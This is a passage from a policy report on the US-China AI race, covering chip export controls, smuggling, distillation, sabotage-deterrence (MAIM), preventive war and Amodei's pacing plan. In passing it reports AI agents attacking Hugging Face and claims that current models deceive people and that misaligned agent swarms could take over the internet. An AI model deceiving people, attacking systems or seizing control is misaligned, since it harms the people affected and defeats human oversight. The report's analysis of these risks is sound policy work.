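Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience. But controls on memory and chipmaking tools keep Huawei's output low, and it can probably sell every chip it makes.

China's government wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022 and set up a national fund for it in 2014. The controls made that effort more urgent and brought Chinese chipmakers customers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips that already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype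 extreme ultraviolet machine, but that the machine hadn't yet made a working chip.

A Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs (Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*). He was advertising his own products, and the production figures don't support his claim. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip to use this method won't arrive until 2030.

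Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that giving up the Chinese market hurt the United States. If Chinese developers depend on Nvidia, they send their money to America and have less reason to improve Huawei's chips. This argument was reasonable while Beijing let them buy freely. But when Washington offered the H200, Beijing rationed it, partly to protect its own industry. Huawei therefore kept most of its customers, and some Chinese companies also got better chips.

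Those extra chips matter because China has so few. At an assumed $30,000 each, the $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned in one quarter would pay for 80,000 H200s, which have about as much computing power as the whole Horinger site. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The evidence therefore suggests that, at least until about 2028, export controls slow China down more than Huawei's growth speeds it up. After that, the net effect depends on whether China learns to make its own chipmaking tools.

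### Do they make China race?

Chinese officials resent the controls. But after four years, China's visible response has been an enormous effort to make chips, and there is no public sign of a crash programme for AGI. This is only weak evidence that controls don't start races, because the controls also deprive China of the chips that such a programme would need.

The two governments are also still talking. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) mentions that they have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and that in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Export controls haven't made cooperation impossible, though the two governments might have cooperated more without them.

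There is hardly any direct evidence on whether a shortage of chips makes Chinese developers less careful, but it plausibly could. A safety test that occupies 1,000 chips uses 10% of a company's capacity if it has 10,000 chips, but only 1% if it has 100,000. A company that trains its model on the answers of a rival's model may also learn less about why its own model behaves as it does. And controls that left China a few months behind and convinced it that America wanted to hold back its development would produce the kind of capable, hostile laggard that takes risks in Stafford and colleagues' model. The model's results are more favorable to controls that leave a rival years behind.

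### Smuggled and rented chips

CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were as powerful as an H100, they would add up to more than one and a half Horingers.

One suspected case may be larger. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, some of whose chips may have gone to China. At $30,000 a chip, $12 billion would buy 400,000, so even a small share reaching China would matter. House Democrats have asked for records on whether officials mishandled the Megaspeed investigation, according to *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026).

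A company that can rent chips doesn't need to smuggle them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May that chips for a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary need a licence. It was less clear whether a Chinese company could rent time on somebody else's chips in a country such as Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's lawyers call the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier deals contestable.

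The November rule closes much of this gap, but probably not all. A Chinese company could still rent fewer than about 760 H100s at each of many data centres, provided nobody had linked them into one system. That would be enough to run a model for customers, but much less useful for training a large one, because chips have to exchange data constantly during training. Front companies are a harder problem, because the exporter needs a licence only if it knows, or ought to know, whom the data centre serves.

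### Copied models

Chinese developers can also make up for a shortage of chips by distilling American models. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model.

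A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the answer to one expensive question many times. The Chinese company keeps the answers from a teacher model after an American company has paid for the computing power to train it. This can happen on a much larger scale than in the Shanghai experiment. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

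Sources disagree about how much distillation narrows the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up so far. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Both sides have an interest in their answer. If distillation is the main reason, the controls are working and America only needs to guard its models better, but if the main reason is the skill of Chinese engineers, chip controls will delay China less than Washington hopes.

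Distillation can't copy everything a leading model does, and the student model still needs chips for training and use. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Distillation is therefore a good way to keep up with the leading developers, but not to overtake them. If China depended on American models' answers, it wouldn't be about to gain a monopoly on AGI, but it could still be close enough behind to make American companies afraid to slow down.

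If China stole a model's weights, it would have the whole model, even one the developer had never released. But it would still need chips to run the model, and with a tenth of the computing power it could run only about a tenth as many copies. Chip controls therefore limit what China could gain from theft.

Export controls are almost useless once a developer has published a model's weights, since anyone can download them. American and Chinese developers now use each other's published models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) points to prominent American developers whose products are built on open Chinese models.

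### China's own controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, lists 14 prohibitions and 26 restrictions. The draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or key infrastructure.

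Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Beijing mainly wants to supervise transfers of the underlying technology, including its use on servers abroad. Already public technology would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. Companies have had to register some transfers since the day of the announcement, and DeepSeek and MiniMax soon completed the process for releasing models openly, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

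The draft is probably in part a response to Washington. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes trade specialist Wendy Cutler warning that the United States might soon retaliate with its own restrictions. The American rule came a month later, but it dealt with a loophole that had worried American officials for years, so it may not have been retaliation.

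The Chinese commerce ministry also said it wants to stop the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own, a reason American officials would recognise. Reuters had reported in July that Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, everyone would be somewhat safer from misuse. But American companies would also learn less about what Chinese laboratories could do, and could more easily imagine the worst.

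### Something to trade

The United States has already bargained with its export controls. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused a rule that extended existing restrictions to companies owned by listed firms. This was part of a truce in which China suspended new limits on its exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. The US government also linked the return of the H20 to rare earths, and it collected a share of the revenue from the H200. So far it has received minerals and money for these concessions, but no promises about AI safety.

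Washington could offer China chips, which Chinese companies plainly want, in return for inspections or a limit on the largest training runs, and China might accept. Washington would have to be careful about when it delivered the chips, because it couldn't take them back if China later abandoned its promises. Selling in small batches, or renting out chips in data centres that the seller could switch off, would keep some leverage.

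The offer will also lose value as Huawei's chips improve, and Beijing's rationing of the H200 suggests that it already values American chips less than many in Washington assume. A government that believes only the controls are preventing a Chinese monopoly on AGI won't trade them for anything.

### Something to count

An agreement to slow AI development would need ways for each side to verify that the other was complying. Chips are suitable for this for the same reasons that governments can control them. Inspectors could count the chips in large data centres more easily than they could track algorithms. Present rules already require exporters to find out where chips are going and data centres to find out whom they serve. Those records could help show whether anyone was gathering enough chips for a forbidden training run.

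Monitoring features on exported chips were designed to let Washington watch China, and they give Beijing no information about American data centres. China would be very unlikely to accept an agreement that only one side could check. It also distrusts American hardware that can track its users. In July 2025, while American lawmakers were proposing location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had "backdoors". Both governments would probably have to help design the monitoring equipment before either trusted it.

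American sales records leave out smuggled chips and the chips Huawei makes. Huawei's output is still small enough for outsiders to estimate from its memory supply and from satellite pictures of data centres, as Epoch AI does. As China makes more of its own chips, American sales records will cover a smaller share of its total, so an agreement that relies on counting chips would be easier to check if it began before Huawei's production grew.

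## Can threats of sabotage keep either side from racing?

Export controls slow a rival by keeping chips from it. A government that found them too weak could threaten to sabotage the rival's AI projects, hoping to deter it from racing. The best-known proposal of this kind takes its name from nuclear deterrence.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons, spread over submarines, silos and airfields, to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction (MAD). Neither side could gain by striking first, since the victim would still strike back. MAD worked only while both countries stayed vulnerable, so in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 they agreed to limit their missile defences.

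### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that AI is already creating a similar standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). With the United States in the lead, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the United States builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, it could dominate China. If it loses control, the superintelligence endangers China anyway.
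2. China therefore has a reason to stop the project without knowing which of the two would happen.
3. Large AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt.
4. The United States foresees the disruption and doesn't race.

The argument also works with the countries reversed. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presented the proposal to a general audience, asks how Americans would react if Beijing had overtaken their laboratories and was close to building AI that could improve itself. MAIM is appealing largely because the same threat would guard against both a rival's monopoly and a rival's loss of control.

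The threat escalates in stages. A state would begin by spying on the project and might then sabotage it covertly. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or their power plants. As a last resort, it could attack targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to make the standoff safer. They propose that each side tell the other what would provoke sabotage, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general war. Countries would build their largest data centres far from cities and accept inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate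 that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

### Seeing the threat in time

A state can't stop a project that it doesn't notice. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two mistakes American spies might make. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and think it was rushing to build superintelligence, which could start a needless conflict. They might also miss a new kind of model that needs few extra chips, and that failure could let China gain a monopoly. Senior American officials said that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025, and its developers credited better algorithms for part of their success.

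Experience since then mostly supports Arnold. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR's researchers could only estimate the company's recent pace within a wide range. Foreign spies would have less access and more reason to assume the worst. They would find misalignment even harder to detect than pace. OpenAI itself took weeks to understand what its agents were doing before the attack on Hugging Face.

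Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections give automated AI research months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to react. They add that most laboratories are so badly guarded that a capable state can learn what it needs. They also point out that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published both Arnold's criticism and this reply.)

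The last point is fair, but it doesn't show that MAIM would work. Lax security also doesn't help both sides equally. Arnold expects Chinese laboratories to be much harder for American spies to penetrate than American laboratories are for Chinese spies, although many Chinese companies publish their models. If he is right, MAIM would restrain the United States more than China.

Better security would also weaken MAIM. In his review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney notes that people who want MAIM to succeed might oppose the highest level of protection for AI projects, because rivals need to see inside them. But weaker security would also let rivals steal the models. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but it is hard to see how a laboratory could shut out every criminal while staying open to Chinese spying.

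### Agreeing where the line is

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, the launch of a nuclear weapon. For MAIM, Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research as the trigger, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country could approach this line in steps too small to justify an attack. Something like this is already happening. METR's evidence suggests that AI does a large and growing share of the research at Anthropic, and the change did not happen on any particular day.

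David Abecassis thinks the line also comes too late. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he argues that once AI can do all the research, a rival may have very little time to respond. A model built to write ordinary software might also be good at AI research, so its developers could cross the line by accident. He would rather draw it much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could see either of these more easily. But the restriction would also deprive everyone of some harmless uses of AI, and the United States would give up far more than China because it has far more chips.

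Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no one has taken down the American power grid. Governments could keep discussing what worries them, and if talks failed, they could use mild sabotage to show a rival that it had gone too far.

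One weakness of the comparison with the power grid is that a state that shuts down another country's grid knows it has attacked that country, while an AI company that automates a little more of its research each month thinks it is doing ordinary business. Its government may think so too. A vague threat could deter an openly declared project to build superintelligence, but it would probably do much less to restrain companies that approach superintelligence gradually.

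### Doing enough damage

Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project, because developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved copy of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. Abecassis has also seen war games in which the American and Chinese sides routinely sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He admits that the sample is small.

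Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND are similarly doubtful about physical attacks. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their view that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that hitting fewer targets would be enough. Today's most advanced projects need enormous data centres, which give off so much heat that they are hard to hide underground. Powerful states could also interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. This would become less true if developers learned to spread their training over many small sites.

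The amount of damage an attack must do depends on which danger the attacker wants to prevent. The best Chinese models have been about seven months behind the American ones on average, so an attack that delayed American developers by seven months could erase their lead and prevent a monopoly. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay counts stealing a model's weights as arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

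But narrowing the gap does not prevent a loss of control. A thief who copies a dangerous AI model creates a second place where people could lose control of it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of careless competitors, if enmity stayed at 0.5, sabotage that cut the leader's lead from 0.2 to 0.1 would also cut its safety from 0.4 to 0.2. Enmity would probably rise after an attack, which would lower safety further. Sabotage that delays a project without stopping it can therefore make a monopoly less likely and misaligned AGI more likely.

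### Why give up a project that a rival might destroy anyway?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses about as much by halting its AI project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well race and hope that the attack fails.

A little algebra shows how serious this is. Let V be the value of winning the race, R the value of holding back, and c any extra loss that the attack causes beyond the loss of the project. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, racing is worth (1 − s) × V + s × (R − c). Holding back is better when

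s > (V − R) / (V − R + c).

| Extra loss from the attack (c), compared with the gain from winning (V − R) | How likely sabotage must be to succeed |
|---|---|
| None | No chance short of certainty is enough |
| A quarter as large | More than 80% |
| Equally large | More than 50% |
| Three times as large | More than 25% |

The RAND objection describes the first row. In the earlier payoff table in the case for racing, a state got 4 if it raced alone and 3 if both held back. If a sabotaged racer got 2, the third row would apply, and the threat would deter a state from racing if the chance of successful sabotage were more than half.

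Abecassis explains why the lower rows are dangerous. Threatening to make a project fail is deterrence by denial, while threatening to hurt the country in other ways as well is deterrence by punishment, which strategists consider less stable and more likely to escalate. If sabotage can't reliably stop an AI project, MAIM has to rely more on punishment. The more a country expects to gain from the project, the heavier the threatened punishment must be, so officials who believe superintelligence would bring permanent world dominance would be especially hard to deter.

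Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. It might also choose less alarming methods to avoid attack. If it kept fortifying its project and refusing inspections, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions. These effects might slow a race. But a government that had already ignored several warnings would be closer to war, and its rivals would have to decide whether to start one.

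### Would anyone carry out the threat?

China might fear American retaliation too much to attack. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Governments also see training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage, so an attacker would have trouble justifying the strike.

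Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms can change, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. As officials come to understand superintelligence, they may see a rival's attempt to build it as an act of war and sabotage as self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb, but they held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. If the United States wouldn't attack China then, it would presumably need a much stronger reason to attack now.

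Data centres have since become targets in a war. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the outages affected banking and payments. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, describe the strikes as retaliation for an American and Israeli attack in February. The episode shows that data centres are hard to protect, but because Iran was already at war, it is much weaker evidence about whether a nuclear power would start a war over one. It also shows that countries outside the race can become targets by hosting another country's computers.

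American strategists have begun to discuss such attacks on China openly. In August 2026, Jacob Stokes argued in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* that Washington should examine how it could keep China from reaching AGI first. His options range from diplomacy and espionage to military strikes on Chinese data centres, and he wants planners to weigh the risk that strikes would lead to a general war. Although this is a think tank's proposal and not government policy, it may give Chinese officials a reason to hide or protect their projects before anybody has agreed on inspections.

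Threats of milder sabotage are credible because spies and hackers already operate against rival states, but these milder forms are also the least likely to stop a well-funded project. Strikes that might stop one could start a nuclear war, so a rival may not believe the threat. MAIM works best if an intermediate form of sabotage can do lasting damage to an AI project without provoking a war, and nobody knows whether one exists.

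### Will restraint be respected?

A threat of sabotage gives a state a reason to hold back only if the state expects that holding back will prevent an attack. China would need to believe that the United States wouldn't attack its ordinary data centres, and that American companies would slow down too. Delaney thinks that if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself, the United States would probably escalate. He expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would also accept limits on its own AI.

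Washington would find it hard to promise never to use a large advantage against Beijing, because nobody could enforce the promise once Washington had the advantage. Delaney suggests building a rule into American AI that forbids it from helping to overthrow foreign governments or letting anyone create a successor without the rule. American leaders might refuse to accept this limit. Chinese inspectors would also have to verify that a secret model really contained the rule and that no other copy lacked it.

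Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government would need inspections to know which projects are dangerous enough to threaten. It could instead threaten ordinary data centres or other targets, but that would amount to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals would still prefer seeing into each other's projects to an all-out race, and that any agreement to slow down would need some way to stop cheating. The threat might therefore help enforce an agreement, even if it couldn't produce one on its own.

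Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and the United States would disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. He also wants the United States to keep investing in AI, learn as much as possible about China's progress and prepare society for AI-assisted attacks and accidents. This resembles Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, described earlier, which relies on withstanding the arrival of AGI.

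The two approaches work against each other. Protection that reassures Mazarr would alarm a government that relied on being able to sabotage its rival. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, with no moment when one country could suddenly disarm the others. If he is right, resilience is the safer choice, because there would be no sudden bid for dominance to stop. But outsiders would be less able to stop a hardened, hidden project if its owner was losing control of it. His case is therefore stronger if the main fear is a rival's monopoly than if it is misaligned AGI.

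### A standoff that rewards striking first

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Under MAD, a country that receives an ambiguous warning can wait, because a first strike can't save the attacker from retaliation. Waiting is dangerous under MAIM because a country's safety depends on attacking before its rival's project succeeds. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

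Wildeford and Delaney add that a cyberattack, unlike a nuclear missile launch, can be hard to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja regard much of this criticism as irrelevant. They say they used MAD to explain MAIM and that their argument doesn't depend on the similarity. A state can stop a project without retaliating for anything, and the fear of sabotage can deter a developer even if the developer would never find out who was responsible.

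That answers the point about identifying the attacker, at least for deterrence. It doesn't remove the pressure to strike early, and uncertainty about the attacker adds another danger. The US government might suspect China if an American training run failed for an ordinary technical reason, or blame China for sabotage by Russia.

### When would a state start a preventive war?

Burdette and Demelash, both at RAND, ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether AGI could tempt states to go to war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to rivals. Their paper, whose later version is *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, sets out the variables that make a preventive attack more or less tempting. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in *Import AI 430* (2025) that AI makes war more likely if people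 believe in powerful AI.

Anyone who advises governments faces a dilemma, because deterrence works only if leaders take superintelligence seriously, but leaders who take it seriously have more reason to attack. Suppose a government sees a 10 percent chance that a rival's AI will destroy it, and believes that an attack would halve that chance but carry a 15 percent risk of nuclear war. The attack would remove 5 percentage points of danger and add about 15, so the government should wait. If its advisers persuade it that the rival's AI is 60 percent likely to destroy it, the same attack would remove 30 points while still adding about 15, and attacking looks rational.

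Whether to attack depends largely on how much the attack would reduce the danger. If it only delayed the rival's AI by a few months, and so cut the danger from 60 percent to 50, the government should still wait. Doubts that an attack would do lasting damage weaken MAIM as a deterrent, but they would also make a preventive war less tempting to leaders who shared them.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* warns that uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower risking nuclear war over another country's seemingly harmless computing. They expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make war less likely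 but leave governments unprepared for misaligned AI. They think an attack would become much more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

Russia might be the most dangerous case. It has a large nuclear arsenal, but its AI industry is too weak to catch up with the leader. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading projects. An agreement between the United States and China would have to reassure Russia too, and Russia would have no large AI project to offer as a concession.

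### Nuclear forces and Taiwan

A race could make a nuclear crisis harder to manage even if nobody tried to sabotage an AI project. Rendall and colleagues fear that a country losing ground might let AI make nuclear launch decisions. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. A secret cyberattack could also leave a government unaware that its forces no longer worked properly. Both sides might then enter a confrontation expecting to win.

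Sabotage would add to these dangers if military and civilian AI shared data centres. An attacker might mean only to interrupt the training of a new model, but the victim might see its military systems fail and fear a larger attack. Delaney warns that an attack on AI could seem more aggressive than its planners intended, because AI is closely tied to economic and military power. Following the advice to build data centres away from cities would save lives in an attack, but it would reduce this confusion only if governments also kept dangerous AI projects separate from the systems that control their weapons.

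Taiwan is the most obvious place for a race to turn into a war. American AI depends on chips made there, and China claims the island. If China blockaded or attacked Taiwan, it could slow American AI without touching American territory. China would lose less of its own supply because of the controls that keep the best chips from it. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

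A war over Taiwan could also spread to data centres. Delaney notes that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less extreme once fighting had begun. Vogt and Kollars add that new clusters of data centres could change what armed forces plan to defend, particularly in the Indo-Pacific. A country such as Malaysia could be attacked for the data centres it hosted, even though it had no say in how the United States and China used AI.

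A crisis that began for other reasons could trigger sabotage that neither side had threatened. If American factories made more of the best chips, the United States would have less to lose in Taiwan. China might then also doubt that the United States would still defend the island.

### What the threat would buy

Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will come to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks it is 60 percent likely to delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens, he thinks the United States is 60 percent likely to back down. Multiplying these figures gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM slows AI substantially. They also imply a 17 percent chance (70 × 60 × 40 percent) that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States doesn't back down. Most such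 clashes might stay well short of nuclear war, but they would carry the greatest risk of it.

To compare the gain with the danger, suppose that losing control of AGI does 100 units of harm and a nuclear war does 50. Suppose also that if the United States backs down, the chance of losing control falls from 30 to 15 percent and nothing else changes. A 25 percent chance that it backs down then saves 3.75 units on average. An added 7.5 percent risk of nuclear war would cancel that gain. The risk would be that high if almost half the clashes in which the United States refused to back down turned nuclear. If backing down cut the chance of losing control only to 25 percent, the average saving would fall to 1.25 units, and nuclear war in about one of every seven such clashes would cancel it.

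The first version favours MAIM and the second might not. Preventing a monopoly would also count in MAIM's favour, while conventional wars and wasted investment would count against it. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a race without MAIM could lead to war, so only the risk of war that MAIM adds should count. On these figures, though, the case for MAIM depends less on how often China attacks than on what developers do with the extra time.

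The threat itself won't make them use that time well. Stopping a project out of fear of attack doesn't make its models better aligned, and its engineers might spend the delay protecting data centres instead of studying the models. Covert tampering could even make a model less predictable. Delaney suggests that a government which suspected this wouldn't trust the model with important military tasks, but one in a hurry might use it anyway.

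MAIM could also discourage the openness that safety work needs. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident, and other companies could learn from its mistakes. If rival governments treated such incidents as grounds for sabotage, a company that admitted its AI had misbehaved might invite an attack. If threats of sabotage made each state hide evidence of danger from the others, they would also undermine the cooperation over shared risks that Root's game models allow for.

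## Can a leader slow down without handing AGI to its rival?

The leading country can use export controls and sabotage to hold a rival back. It can also slow down its own companies without anyone else's consent, but the rival could then catch up and get AGI first.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

Dario Amodei's essays of September and November 2026 are the best-known attempt to get around this problem. He proposes pacing, which means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to act on their own or deceive anyone. He compares learning about alignment from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can act on their own and deceive people, so he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce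 the risk. In September he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the internet.

His plan has three steps, which governments and companies needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
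2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply.

Anthropic has already let in embedded evaluators. Coordination between companies is harder, partly because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) point out that the industry hasn't settled what "paced" development would mean. It could mean limiting what models can do, or how much computing power goes into building new ones. They add that almost as much risk would remain if one major developer stayed out.

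In November Amodei turned the plan into principles for an American law. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, have outsiders test them and host embedded evaluators. The government could block a dangerous model's release or even its training. He also proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After building a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic will try a voluntary wait of 14 days.

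### What the wait would achieve

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of such waits with its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays:

| Length of the wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
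| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The ranges around these medians are wide. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland considers generous. In his model, postponing one large training run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects the real delay would be slightly longer.

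A laboratory that delays using a new model can lose less time than the delay lasts, because its researchers keep working with the older model. Suppose the new model would double their pace. During a 75-day delay, they do work that would have taken 37.5 days with the new model, so they lose 37.5 days. If the new model would make them only 25 percent faster, they lose 15 days. The losses add up from one model to the next and grow as AI does more of the research, which is probably why the later milestone slips further.

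The rule could have a large loophole. If a company may sell a new model while its own researchers are waiting, Chinese developers could use that model to improve theirs before the company is allowed to do the same. To prevent this, the wait would also have to apply to customers who build AI, or companies would have to delay the release.

### Does any slowdown help China?

When an American company waits, China gains time to catch up, which is the usual objection to waiting. The best Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average. Even if nothing slowed China down, the 60 to 90 day wait would still leave the United States about five months ahead when AI research became fully automated, but only two to three and a half months ahead when AI could do nearly all white-collar work.

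Slowing down may shrink the American lead less than expected. Chinese companies learn partly from American models, so slower progress in America would slow them too. The United States also has far more computing power, which should matter more as AI takes over the research.

According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China, must weigh the rivalry against the need for safety, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He therefore asks Congress to pass three bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) to keep China from getting advanced chips and the tools for making them. In effect, he wants export controls to make the slowdown possible.

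The objection is much stronger against a complete American stop. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for a worldwide halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Bauschard, who thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues.

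If the United States paused, it could still resume when China caught up and before China overtook it, provided American officials could see this happening and the laboratories had kept their staff and chips ready. But by then it would have lost its whole lead, and the two countries would be racing side by side.

### Would a leader spend its lead on safety?

A lead makes AGI safer only if the leader uses it for safety work. *Against SURA* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, defends a plan for doing so if nobody achieves a global pause. The companies that take alignment seriously would get as far ahead as possible, then stop just short of superintelligence. They would "burn the lead" by using their very advanced AI for alignment research, and release a superintelligence at the last moment before less careful companies overtook them. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to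 think of a better one if there is no pause.

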